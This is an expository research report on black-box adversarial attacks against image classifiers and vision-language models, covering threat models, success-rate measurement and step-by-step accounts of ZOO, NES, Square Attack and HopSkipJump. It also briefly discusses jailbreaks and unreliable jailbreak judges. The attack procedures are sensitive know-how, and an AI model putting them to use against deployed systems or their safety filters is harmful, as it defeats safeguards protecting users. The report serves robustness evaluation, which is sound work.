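# Black-Box Adversarial Attacks and the Robustness of Transformer and Multimodal Models

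## What a black-box attack is and how robustness is measured

A black-box adversarial attack makes a machine-learning model err by slightly altering its input, without access to the model's weights or gradients. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and the gradients give the rate at which the output changes as each number in the input changes. A white-box attacker has access to both. In either setting, the altered input is an adversarial example, which *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines as an input designed specifically to force an erroneous output. A robust model keeps giving correct outputs on such inputs.

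The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) dates the first adversarial examples against spam filters to 2004. In 2013, two research groups independently found an effective way to generate them for neural networks by following the gradients, which required white-box access. NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical kind because most people who might attack a commercial model can reach it only through its public interface.

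### The attack as an optimisation problem

Let f be the model, x an input, y the correct output and δ the perturbation, which is the change the attacker adds to x. A loss function L increases as the model's output moves away from a chosen answer. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) states the two standard goals as follows.

- Untargeted attack: choose δ to maximise L(f(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.
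- Targeted attack: choose δ to minimise L(f(x + δ), t), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, where t is the output the attacker wants.

The constraint keeps the attacker from swapping one picture for another. ε is the perturbation budget, and its meaning depends on the norm used to measure the size of δ. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, each rescaled from the usual 0 to 255 range to between 0 and 1. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. With ε = 16/255, the attacker may change all the values, each by up to 16 steps up or down on the 0 to 255 scale, or about 6% of the range.

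The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary length of δ as a vector, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A perturbation that moves every value by 16/255 has an ℓ2 norm of about 24.3. With an ℓ2 budget of 24.3, an attacker could instead change about 590 values from black to white and leave the rest alone. An ℓ∞ budget therefore limits the attacker to faint changes, which can cover the whole picture, while an ℓ2 budget also allows a few glaring spots.

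The benchmark *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) follows common practice for transfer attacks by using 1,000 images of 224 by 224 pixels and an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255. Other work allows only 8/255, and the success rate at one budget does not predict the rate at the other. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues point out in *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024) that norms such as ℓ∞ do not track human vision well. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm bounds fit real threats poorly, but defend them because they make robustness well defined and because a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail under looser, more realistic conditions.

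Attacks on text have no comparable perturbation budget. The best-studied attack on language models is the jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to answer a request its developer trained it to refuse. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, explain why bounding the prompt makes little sense. Image attacks must stay close to the original because turning a cat into a dog would change a classifier's answer trivially, but a harmful answer from a language model is a failure whatever the prompt looked like. Researchers therefore almost always leave the prompt unbounded.

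### What the attacker can observe

*SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks* (Suya, Suri et al., 2023) surveys 164 attacks on image classifiers and sorts them by what is available to the attacker. The main division is whether the attacker can query the victim model (the model under attack) while building the input.

A query attack sends inputs to the model and learns from the replies. Score feedback is the most informative kind and gives a numerical confidence for every class or for the top few. The attacker can then track the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other, and keep changes that lower it. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) sets two limits, a number of queries n and a perturbation size, and the attack succeeds if the margin falls below zero before the queries run out. Many score attacks use the replies to estimate the model's gradient,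 which the attacker cannot see. Label feedback gives only the chosen class, so most small changes to the input have no visible effect. Chatbots and captioning services return text feedback, which the attacker must first convert into some measure of progress.

In a transfer attack, the attacker builds the input on a surrogate model, to which they have full access, and relies on the same input also fooling the victim. This doesn't require the victim's responses. In the threat model of *Defense That Attacks* (2025), the attacker sends the victim no queries while building the input. Hybrid attacks combine transfer and queries, for example by using a surrogate to find a good starting point and queries to refine it.

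Zhang and colleagues call query attacks "gray-box" and keep "black-box" for transfer attacks, because a reply already reveals something about the victim model. NIST calls both black-box, as this report does, and applies "gray-box" to an attacker who knows part of the system, such as its architecture. Attacks labeled black-box can also rely on information the attacker should not have. *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues, 2025) found that many transfer experiments use the victim's own training data or its number of classes, which inflates the measured success. Transferring an attack between two models trained on the same images is far easier than transferring it from a public surrogate to a commercial service whose training data is private.

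### The models under attack

A convolutional network applies small filters across the image. Each layer combines values from a small neighbourhood, so the network combines information from distant parts of the image only after many layers. A vision transformer first cuts the image into patches and turns each patch into a vector called a token. With a common patch size of 16 by 16 pixels, a 224 by 224 image gives 196 patches of 768 values each. Each attention layer then updates every token with a weighted mixture of all the others, using weights computed from the tokens themselves. A change in one corner of the image can therefore affect the whole representation within a single layer.

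Language models process word pieces in the same way. These tokens come from a fixed vocabulary, so an attacker can replace one but cannot change it by 6%, and a search over prompts has to move in discrete steps.

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has an image encoder that turns a picture into a vector and a text encoder that does the same for a caption. Training pulls the vectors of matching pictures and captions together and pushes mismatched ones apart. To classify a picture, the user picks the candidate caption whose vector is nearest to the picture's. An attack on such a model moves the picture's vector towards that of a wrong caption.

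A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. An image encoder, often from the CLIP family, turns the image into vectors, a connecting layer converts these into a form the language model can process alongside word tokens, and the language model writes the answer. Jain and colleagues call the encoder a weak point because developers often pretrain it on large image collections, and its known weaknesses carry over into the larger system. An attacker may therefore know a model closely related to the encoder while knowing nothing about the other components.

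### Counting successes

Attack success rate is the share of attempted inputs on which the attack achieves its goal. On a classifier with 1,000 classes, a targeted attack must produce one specific label, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any of the 999 incorrect labels, so the two rates should not be ranked together.

The attack success rate also depends on which images are counted. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) counts only images that the victim classified correctly before the attack. The untargeted formula in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) counts every altered image that the victim gets wrong. Suppose a classifier is right on 80 of 100 clean images and an attack flips 40 of those. The success rate is 50% under the first rule and 60% under the second if the 20 original mistakes remain mistakes. Accuracy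 under attack, the share of all images that the model still classifies correctly, is 40% in both cases, but readers also need the clean accuracy to know how much of the loss the attack caused.

Query attacks are also measured by the number of queries they need, and published counts vary widely. NIST puts recent methods typically below 1,000 queries, while *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives up to tens of thousands for attacks that see only the model's labels. Both figures may be correct, because an attack that stops at the first wrong label within a generous perturbation budget needs far fewer queries than one that starts from a large perturbation and keeps shrinking it. A query count is therefore informative only alongside the perturbation size reached and the share of inputs on which the attack gave up. Suya and colleagues also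 count the attacker's computing time, which most comparisons of transfer attacks leave out.

### Scoring answers in text

When a model outputs text rather than a label that is either right or wrong, someone has to decide whether the attack succeeded. The simplest method is to search for keywords. Jailbreak studies often count an answer as a success if it contains none of a list of refusal phrases. For altered images, researchers can check whether the victim model's description contains the keywords of the target picture. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) uses three thresholds for this. The same attack on GPT-4o scored 82% when a quarter of the keywords had to match, 54% when half had to match and 13% when all had to match.

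The absence of a refusal is weak evidence of harm. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) translated 50 forbidden requests into languages with little training data and sent them to three open models. Keyword matching counted 144 of the 150 cases as successes, while a judge model (a language model with written instructions for grading answers) counted 4. The researchers read one model's 50 final answers and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English.

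Judge models make errors, which are measured by precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful answers that the judge flags. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) checked judges against 596 human-labeled answers. A classifier trained for the task had a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974, so it caught nearly all the harmful answers but also flagged some harmless ones. Three general chat models had precision between 0.81 and 0.94, but their recall ranged from 0.06 to 0.65. A judge with a recall of 0.06 misses 94 of every 100 successful attacks, which makes a vulnerable model look safe.

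*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that judges performed even worse, close to chance, on 6,642 human-labelled answers from attack experiments. This is partly because human labellers saw only answers that another automated judge had already flagged. The sample therefore excludes the plain refusals that any judge gets right, and it can't show how many successful attacks were missed by the judge that flagged them. The finding is most relevant to inflated success rates. After the researchers multiplied each attack's success rate by the judge's precision, the attack that had ranked first in one comparison came last. That attack samples many answers and keeps the one the judge rates most harmful, so it also picks up answers that the judge wrongly rates as harmful.

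Repeated attempts raise the attack success rate even with a perfect judge. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of K attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K, which is about 60% for p = 1% and K = 90. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) distinguishes the average success rate over attempts from success on any of N attempts and from success by any of several attack variants. Published papers call all three "attack success rate". In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) liken mixing such rates to a drug trial that compares two-year survival in one group with three-year survival in the other.

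### A failed attack and a robust model

When an attack finds no adversarial example, one may still exist that a different search or different settings would find. Computing the true worst case within a budget usually takes too much computation, so accuracy under any particular attack is an upper limit on the accuracy that would remain under the best possible one. Ordinary random sampling is also unlikely to find rare failures. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails once in a billion. *Contract And Conquer* (2026) notes that the known black-box methods do not guarantee success, so a failed black-box search is especially weak evidence of robustness.

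Defences have often appeared robust because they were tested with weak attacks. Some make the gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples, an effect known as gradient masking. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that researchers evaded ten detection methods in one early study, broke seven of nine defences from a single 2018 conference, and later broke thirteen more. They used adaptive attacks, which the attacker designs for a specific defence.

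Carlini and colleagues list checks that detect a weak attack. Success should rise with ε and eventually reach 100%. At ε = 128/255, an attacker can turn every picture into the same uniform grey, so if a classifier still seems accurate, that is a sign that the attack is broken. If the search has finished, doubling the number of steps should not change the result. If a black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box attack on the same model, that is strong evidence of masked gradients. Robustness to a well-made white-box attack implies robustness to black-box attackers under the same budget, but the reverse does not follow.

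The same asymmetry limits what different studies can establish. A theorem about queries applies only to models that meet its assumptions. Researchers can attribute a difference to architecture only if training data, training method and attack effort are the same for each model. A successful transfer test shows that the victim is vulnerable, but a failed one may be due to the surrogate. A failure is therefore useful evidence of robustness mainly when the inputs worked on the surrogate and the researchers tried several strong methods. How much a test of a defence shows depends on the strength of the adaptive attack it uses.

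Tests of commercial systems include the filters and preprocessing that real attackers face. However, providers change these systems without notice, and Rando and colleagues warn that outsiders often cannot identify the version they tested or repeat the result. Records from deployed services come closest to showing what attackers do and what resources they use, but they include only the attempts that somebody noticed.

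## Search with scores: the theory of estimating gradients from queries

A white-box attacker computes the gradient of the loss and moves the image along it. With score feedback, the attacker can only measure the loss at chosen images and must estimate the gradient from those measurements. The simplest method, finite differences, does this one colour value at a time. The attacker queries two copies of the image, one with a small amount h added to a single colour value of one pixel and one with h subtracted from it, then divides the difference in loss by 2h. The result approximates the slope for that value, with an error that shrinks as h². A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so a single gradient takes 301,056 queries, and an attack may need hundreds of gradients.

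### ZOO: a few values at a time

*ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) made finite differences usable against a large network. The name stands for zeroth-order optimisation, or optimisation from function values alone. The attack picks 128 of the image's values at random, estimates the slope for each with two queries, changes those values and picks again, so the image starts to change after 256 queries. The loss uses the logarithms of the scores because a well-trained classifier often gives one class nearly all the confidence, and the remaining scores barely move.

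Three further steps reduce the search. The attacker optimises a coarse perturbation of 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 values, and enlarges it to the size of the image. If progress stalls, the attacker refines the grid to 64 by 64 and later to 128 by 128. On these finer grids, the attacker samples more often from regions where the perturbation has already changed a lot, which tend to lie near the main object.

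The victim model was Inception-v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Its input images are larger, with 268,203 values each. Chen and colleagues allowed 1,500 rounds per image, or 192,000 slope estimates and 384,000 queries. The untargeted attack succeeded on 88.9% of 150 images, with perturbations about three times as long in the ℓ2 norm as those of a white-box attack. They also tried to make the model classify one picture of a bagel as a "grand piano", a class it scored at 0.0006%. The attack first succeeded in round 15,227, after about 3.9 million queries. It failed on this picture without the growing grid.

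### Estimating the gradient from random directions

ZOO measures the slope along one value at a time. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) measures it along random directions that change every value at once. It adapts natural evolution strategies (NES), an existing method for optimising without derivatives.

Let L(x) be the loss at image x and g its gradient there. The attacker draws n random vectors u₁, …, uₙ, each with d independent entries from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, where d is the number of values in the image. For a small step σ, the estimate is

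ĝ = (1/n) Σ [L(x + σuᵢ) − L(x − σuᵢ)] / (2σ) · uᵢ.

Each direction costs two queries. To see why the estimate is right on average, expand the loss around x:

L(x ± σu) = L(x) ± σ(g·u) + terms in σ² ± terms in σ³ + …

Subtracting one version from the other cancels L(x) and the σ² terms. Dividing by 2σ leaves g·u, the slope along u, plus an error of order σ². Each direction thus contributes roughly (g·u)u, whose i-th entry is Σⱼ gⱼuⱼuᵢ. Because the entries of u are independent, the mean of uⱼuᵢ is 1 when j = i and 0 otherwise, so the mean of the sum is gᵢ. The average of ĝ is therefore g, up to the σ² error.

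The noise follows from a similar calculation. Rotate the axes so that g points along the first one. The squared length of (g·u)u is then ‖g‖² · u₁²(u₁² + u₂² + … + u_d²). The mean of u₁⁴ is 3 and each of the other d − 1 products has mean 1, so the total is (d + 2)‖g‖². Subtracting the squared length of the mean and averaging over n independent directions gives

mean of ‖ĝ − g‖² = (d + 1)‖g‖² / n.

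With 50 directions and d = 150,528, the noise is about 55 times as long as the gradient. The cosine of the angle between ĝ and g, which would be 1 for a perfect estimate, is about √(n/d) = √(50/150,528) ≈ 0.018. Raising it to 0.5 would take about 50,000 directions, or 100,000 queries.

Duchi, Jordan and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization*, had already proved a general version of both results for an estimator that queries x and x + σu. The estimator's bias vanishes as σ shrinks, but its mean squared length can exceed the gradient's by a factor proportional to d.

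### Why such a poor estimate still makes progress

Almost all the noise is perpendicular to the gradient, so it wastes movement but leaves the loss unchanged to first order. As long as the steps are small enough for the slopes to be accurate, ĝ·g is the average of the squares (g·uᵢ)², which cannot be negative, so the estimate never points in a direction of decreasing loss.

The small gains also add up over many steps. Suppose the attacker takes 100 steps of equal length, each estimated from 50 fresh directions, while the true gradient hardly changes. The parts of the steps along the gradient all point the same way, so their sum grows 100-fold, while the independent noise grows only 10-fold. After 10,000 queries, the combined movement has a cosine of about 0.18 with the gradient.

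Under an ℓ∞ budget, an attacker usually needs only the sign of each gradient entry, because the best first-order move shifts every input value by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018), in *Prior Convictions*, tested how many signs have to be right. They set a random 20% of the signs correctly, chose the rest by coin flip and took one step with ε = 0.05. The classifier then misclassified more than 60% of ImageNet images.

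In that experiment, 20% of the signs were correct and coin flips got half of the rest right, so about 60% of all signs were correct. If all gradient entries had the same size, an estimate from 50 directions would get about 50.7% of the signs right, and reaching 60% would take roughly 19,000 queries. The experiment therefore does not show that 50 directions are enough for a single step, and the rest of the explanation must be that the attack takes many steps.

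The NES attack takes many steps, and at each one it moves every value according to the sign of its estimated slope and clips the result to the budget. Ilyas, Engstrom and their colleagues tested targeted attacks on Inception-v3 with ε = 0.05. The attack succeeded on 99.2% of 1,000 images with a median of 11,550 queries, about 2% of the 536,406 needed for one full finite-difference gradient of that network. The researchers also used the estimator against a commercial image service.

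### Using the structure of images

*Prior Convictions* also proves that NES is nearly as good as least squares, the standard way of recovering an unknown vector from a few linear measurements. Least squares is statistically optimal when the attacker knows nothing about the gradient, so getting by with even fewer queries requires some prior knowledge of it. Ilyas and colleagues identified two regularities in gradients that provide such knowledge.

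Gradients change slowly during an attack. In NES attacks on ImageNet images, the gradients at successive steps had a cosine of about 0.9, so discarding each estimate after one step wastes queries. Neighbouring pixels also tend to have similar gradient entries. An attacker can therefore divide the image into k by k pixel tiles and estimate one number for each colour in each tile, which cuts the dimension by a factor of k². By the formula √(n/d), this improves the estimate's cosine by a factor of k, reduced by whatever detail the tiles lose. With 4 by 4 tiles, tiling helps if the tiled gradient has a cosine above 0.25 with the true one.

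Their attack, Bandits, uses both regularities. It keeps a running estimate of the gradient on the tiles. In each round it moves the image along the estimate, then makes two versions of the estimate, one with a random vector added and one with the same vector subtracted. It tests each version with one query and shifts the estimate towards the better one. The name comes from bandit problems, in which a player learns only the payoff of the action they chose.

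On Inception-v3 with an ℓ∞ budget and at most 10,000 queries, NES failed on 22.2% of images and Bandits on 4.6%. The query averages include only successful attacks. The version of Bandits that reuses old estimates but has no tiles averaged 1,781 queries, against 1,735 for NES, because its average included harder images that NES never solved. On the images where NES succeeded, that version averaged 1,214 queries and the full version averaged 703.

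*Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) introduced SimBA, an attack that does not estimate the gradient. SimBA picks a direction from a fixed set of perpendicular directions and adds a small step along it. It keeps the step if the score of the correct class falls. Otherwise it tries subtracting the step, and if that also fails, it moves on to another direction. Because the directions are perpendicular and never reused, T accepted steps of length s produce a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of exactly s√T. For example, 400 steps of length 0.2 give a norm of 4.

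The choice of directions affects how many queries the attack needs. A single-value direction changes one colour of one pixel, while a low-frequency direction is a smooth wave of light and dark across the whole image. If the loss were exactly linear, either adding or subtracting a direction would always lower the correct class's score. On ResNet-50, another convolutional network, this happened for 73% of the sampled single-value directions and 98% of the low-frequency ones. Using low-frequency directions reduced the median number of queries from 944 to 582.

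However, a smaller search space may contain no adversarial example. In targeted attacks, the low-frequency version needed a median of 4,854 queries, compared with 7,038 for the single-value version, but it failed on about 2.5% of images after 60,000 queries, while the single-value version succeeded on every image. ZOO has the same trade-off. Its 32 by 32 grid had failed on the bagel picture even in an untargeted attack.

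### Square Attack step by step

Like SimBA, *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) tries a change and keeps it if it helps, but each change is much larger. The untargeted ℓ∞ version works as follows.

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, shifting each colour value in a stripe up or down by the full ε at random.
2. Query the image and compute the margin between the correct class and its nearest rival.
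3. Choose a square at a random position. For each of the three colours, choose up or down at random and set the perturbation to +ε or −ε throughout the square.
4. Query the new image. If the margin is lower, keep the change. Otherwise restore the previous image.
5. Repeat with squares that shrink on a fixed schedule, and stop when the margin falls below zero or the queries run out.

In a 224 by 224 image, a starting square that covers 5% of the picture has an area of 0.05 × 224² ≈ 2,509 pixels and a side of √2,509 ≈ 50 pixels. One step can change 50 × 50 × 3 = 7,500 values. With ε = 16/255, a pixel inside the square with an original red value of 120 might currently be perturbed to 136. If the attack draws "down" for red, the value falls to 104. If it draws "up", the value stays at 136, but neighbouring red values with a perturbation of −ε rise to +ε.

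Suppose the correct class scored 0.55 before the step and its nearest rival 0.25, so the margin was 0.30. If the new scores are 0.51 and 0.27, the margin falls to 0.24 and the attack keeps the square. If they are 0.56 and 0.24, the margin rises to 0.32 and the attack discards it. The model still classifies the image correctly in both cases, so the search continues. Over a run of 10,000 queries, the square's area halves eight times, quickly at first and then more slowly, so its side shrinks from 50 pixels to 35, then 25, and finally 3. Large squares find a promising pattern quickly, and small ones adjust it when most large changes would increase the margin.

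The design is efficient mainly for two reasons. First, every value stays at the edge of the budget, where Andriushchenko and colleagues observed that successful perturbations usually lie. Second, squares suit convolutional networks. A filter responds most strongly when the change covers its whole window, and a square contains more such windows than any other shape of equal area. For example, a 7 by 7 filter fits in 1,936 positions inside a 50 by 50 square, but in only 1,666 inside a 20 by 125 rectangle of the same area. This second reason does not by itself predict how well squares work on a vision transformer.

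In an experiment on ResNet-50 that varied one choice at a time, changing scattered pixels took 339 queries on average, while changing rectangles took 93 and squares 73. Keeping the changed pixels together reduced the average far more than using squares instead of rectangles did. Choosing an independent sign for each pixel in the square raised the average from 73 to 153.

The table gives early results on Inception-v3. The ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 is about 13/255, and the averages and medians include only successful attacks.

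| Attack | Goal | Budget | Queries per image | Success | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | untargeted | none fixed | up to 384,000 | 88.9% | Chen and colleagues |
| NES | targeted | ℓ∞, 0.05 | median 11,550 | 99.2% | Ilyas and colleagues |
| Bandits | untargeted | ℓ∞, 0.05 | mean 957, median 218 | 96.6% | Andriushchenko and colleagues |
| Square Attack | untargeted | ℓ∞, 0.05 | mean 197, median 24 | 99.7% | Andriushchenko and colleagues |
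| SimBA, low-frequency | untargeted | ℓ2, 5 | mean 651, median 564 | 64.5% | Andriushchenko and colleagues |
| Square Attack | untargeted | ℓ2, 5 | mean 1,100, median 385 | 92.9% | Andriushchenko and colleagues |

Query counts did fall from ZOO to Square Attack, but the table overstates the drop because the attacks' goals and budgets differ. SimBA's average is lower in the ℓ2 rows, again because it fails on the hard images. On the images that SimBA, Bandits and Square Attack all solved, Square Attack averaged 352 queries and SimBA 647. The same attack can also give different results when different teams test it. Against ResNet-50, Guo and colleagues measured 5,251 queries and 80.5% success for Bandits, while Andriushchenko and colleagues measured 939 queries and 93.2% success with an ℓ2 budget of 5. Both teams reported using the suggested settings.

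### Why Square Attack is still a standard test

Square Attack compares two margins at a time and never divides a small difference in loss by a small step. This helps when a defence masks the gradient, for instance by making the loss almost flat around each image. Finite differences then return zeros or noise, but changing a whole square by 2ε can still reach a region where the scores vary.

Andriushchenko and colleagues showed this on a model trained to resist ℓ∞ perturbations of handwritten digits, which they attacked with an ℓ2 budget of 2.5. A white-box gradient attack with 100 random restarts reduced its accuracy to 36.0%, Bandits to 32.4%, SimBA to 75.8%, and a single run of Square Attack to 2.4%. When a black-box attack beats a white-box one, it is a sign of masked gradients, and Carlini and colleagues recommend checking for it. AutoAttack, a widely used set of attacks for testing defences,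 therefore includes Square Attack alongside its gradient-based attacks.

Query counts from 2017 to 2019 are out of date, but recent papers still use Square Attack as a baseline. According to *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), the strongest score attacks need only dozens of queries, while label attacks need thousands. Recent improvements mostly change how the attack chooses its next step. *Superpixel Attack* (2025) replaces squares with regions that follow the content of the image. *Opportunistic Target Selection* (2026) commits an untargeted attack to one wrong class early in the search. Square Attack's margin loss already steers it towards the nearest rival class, but other losses, such as one based only on the correct class's score, let the search drift between rivals. *Black-box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions* (2025) runs the square search using a model's written comparisons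 instead of scores.

Two general-purpose optimisers have come close to Square Attack without clearly replacing it. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025) moves a group of candidate perturbations towards the best ones. With square-shaped noise, it averaged 227 queries on the hardest of three ImageNet models, against 197 for Square Attack, and failed more often (1.2% against 0.3%). In tests on 100 images from each of three datasets, the method in *Power Homotopy for Zeroth-Order Non-Convex Optimizations* (2025) found much smaller perturbations than Square Attack, but it failed on some ImageNet images, while Square Attack succeeded on every image. Square Attack's perturbations are larger partly by design, since it uses its whole perturbation budget from the first query and stops at the first success.

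*Revisiting derivative-free optimization algorithms in the context of black-box adversarial attacks* (Royer, 2026) describes Square Attack as a form of direct search, which tries moves and compares the results without estimating a gradient. According to Royer, randomness and the use of structure let such methods handle the many variables in an image. Even a 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072 variables, while BOBYQA, an established solver, normally handles a few hundred.

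### How the query cost grows with dimension

Theorists study how many queries a method needs in the worst case over a class of problems. An upper bound is a number of queries within which some method can solve every problem in the class, and a lower bound is the least that any method must use on at least one of them. Here η is the required accuracy, since ε already stands for the perturbation budget.

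For convex losses, which have no false minima, the number of queries needed is known up to a constant factor. Suppose the gradient's average length is at most G and the solution lies within a distance R. Duchi and colleagues proved that after k pairs of queries in d dimensions, the expected error is at most about 2RG√(d/k), so reaching accuracy η takes on the order of d/η² queries. They also proved a lower bound of the same order. A method with access to gradients needs about 1/η² of them, so using loss values alone takes about d times as many queries.

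A neural network's loss is not convex in the image, so finding its global optimum is generally infeasible. Theorists instead look for a nearly stationary point, where the gradient's norm is at most η. For smooth losses on images with d dimensions, known methods need on the order of d/η² queries when the loss values are exact and d/η⁴ when they are noisy. Until recently, lower bounds treated dimension and accuracy separately. For exact values, they showed only that the number of queries must grow with the larger of d and 1/η², not with their product. This left open whether an attacker could learn the useful directions once and reuse them at every later step. For d = 150,528 and η = 0.1, ignoring constants, the larger factor gives about 150,000 queries and the product about 15 million.

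Two papers from October 2026 show that the query requirements do multiply in the worst case. *Joint Lower Bounds for Zeroth-Order Nonconvex Optimization on Euclidean Balls* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves this for noisy values when all queries stay inside a ball. An automated research system based on GPT-5.6 Sol did nearly all the work. The proof builds a loss with a long chain of separate regions, where the direction from each region to the next is hidden and what the searcher learns in one region doesn't help later. The proof sets the ball's radius to suit this construction, so the radius does not correspond to an attacker's budget.

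Xia and Yuan (2026), in *On Global Joint Lower Bounds in Zeroth-Order Nonconvex Optimization*, removed the ball and proved lower bounds of order d/η⁴ for noisy values and d/η² for exact ones, which match what known methods achieve. The bounds hold even for methods that use randomness and choose each query based on all earlier replies. They assume that the loss's slope and the slope's rate of change are bounded, that the starting value is within a fixed amount of the minimum, and that d is large compared with 1/η². A classifier that always returns the same scores for the same image corresponds to the exact case, while one that adds fresh randomness to each reply is closer to the noisy case.

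These bounds are a poor guide to how many queries a particular trained network will withstand. They show that some losses are hard to optimize because each stage of the search depends on a new, unrelated direction. In the NES attacks, by contrast, successive gradients had a cosine similarity of 0.9, and neighbouring entries within a gradient were similar. Square Attack fooled ResNet-50 with a median of 11 queries, even though the input has 150,528 values. A higher image resolution does not necessarily protect a model, because the attacker can keep searching on a coarse grid and enlarge the result.

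The upper bounds give the attacker an equally weak guarantee. Andriushchenko and colleagues proved that a variant of Square Attack reaches a nearly stationary point, with the gradient shrinking as one over the square root of the number of steps. The proof assumes a smooth loss, ignores clipping to the budget and gives each pixel in the square its own random sign. It doesn't cover the faster version with one sign per colour, because a gradient that alternates like a chessboard can cancel out across a uniform square. Even where the theorem applies, a stationary point need not be an adversarial example. The loss can be flat around an image that the model still classifies correctly, and steep where a successful attack crosses the decision boundary.

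## Search with labels only: following the decision boundary

When an attacker sees only labels and a small change to the image doesn't flip the label, the attacker can't tell whether the image moved closer to another class. The loss is a step function that changes only at the decision boundary, the surface in the space of images where the label changes, so finite differences are almost always zero. The attacker can learn something about direction only near the boundary, where a small change can flip the label.

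Label-only attacks usually start from a misclassified image, however distorted, and shrink the perturbation while keeping the wrong label. They can stop at any time and still have an image that the model misclassifies, so researchers compare them by how much distortion remains after a given number of queries.

### Boundary Attack

*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced Boundary Attack, the first label-only attack to work on ImageNet. An untargeted attack starts from random noise that the victim model misclassifies, and a targeted attack starts from any image of the target class. In each round, the attacker takes a random sideways step that keeps the distance to the original image constant. If the label is still wrong, the attacker moves slightly towards the original and checks the label again.

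The attacker adjusts the length of the sideways steps according to how often they succeed. Near a flat boundary, about half of them should stay on the misclassified side. If far fewer do, the boundary curves over the length of a step, and the attacker shortens the step. The search ends when the size of the moves towards the original shrinks to zero.

On ResNet-50, Boundary Attack's median squared change per value was 1.0 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ for a strong white-box attack by Carlini and Wagner. But it used an average of 1.2 million queries per image, because it uses each query only to accept or reject one random move. Brendel and colleagues also attacked two commercial Clarifai models that recognise brands and celebrities, using only the top name returned. Some perturbations were as small as those on ImageNet, but most had a squared change of 10⁻³ to 10⁻², which left slightly visible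 noise in some pictures.

### HopSkipJump step by step

*HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) also uses information from the moves that Boundary Attack would reject. Let S(z) be the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the correct class at image z. The boundary is where S = 0, and the gradient of S is normal (perpendicular) to it. The attacker sees only the sign φ(z), which is +1 if the victim misclassifies z and −1 otherwise. Round t has three steps.

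1. Search along the line from the current misclassified image to the original x, halving the interval each time, until a point xₜ lies just on the misclassified side of the boundary.
2. Query n points around xₜ and estimate the normal from their signs.
3. Move from xₜ along the estimated normal by ‖xₜ − x‖/√t, halving the step until the new image is misclassified. The next round searches from there back towards x.

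The estimator in step 2 is

v = (1/n) Σ φ(xₜ + σuᵢ) uᵢ,

where the uᵢ are random vectors of length 1 and σ is a small radius. Directions that lead to a wrong label count positively and the others negatively, so the average points towards the misclassified side. In practice, the attack subtracts the mean sign from each φ, which reduces the noise when most of the signs agree. It uses 100√t directions in round t.

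Suppose an image has only two values, the original is (0, 0), and the model mislabels any image (a, b) with 3a + 4b ≥ 20. The boundary is a straight line with normal (0.6, 0.8), and its nearest point to the original is (2.4, 3.2), at distance 4. The attacker starts at (10, 0) and searches along the line back to the original. The first query, at (5, 0), returns the correct label, so the boundary lies between 5 and 10. The next, at (7.5, 0), returns a wrong label. Each query halves the interval, so ten queries shrink it from 10 to 10/2¹⁰ ≈ 0.0098. The search ends near (6.67, 0).

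The attacker queries four points, a short way right, up, left and down, and gets the signs +, +, − and −. These give an estimated normal of (1, 1) scaled to length 1, which is 8 degrees off the true normal. A step of length 6.67 along the estimate reaches (11.39, 4.72), and a new search towards the original ends near (4.30, 1.78), at distance 4.65. If the attacker kept using the same four directions, the distance would approach 4.04. The minimum is 4, so this rough normal is enough to get within about 1% of it.

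A real image needs a much finer search. With d = 150,528 values, a random vector of length 1 has a component of only about 1/√d = 1/388 along the normal. If xₜ is much further from the boundary than σ/388, almost all the signs agree and the estimate is useless. HopSkipJump therefore sets σ to 1/d of the current distance and narrows the search to 1/d^1.5 of that distance, which takes 26 queries instead of ten.

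At the boundary, labels are almost as informative as scores. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the cosine between the boundary's normal and an estimate of it from n signs, which is about √(2n/πd) in d dimensions. For 100 queries this is 0.021, slightly better than the 0.018 that NES gets from the same number using two queries per direction. Most of the extra queries needed with label feedback therefore come from starting with a large perturbation and finding the boundary again in every round.

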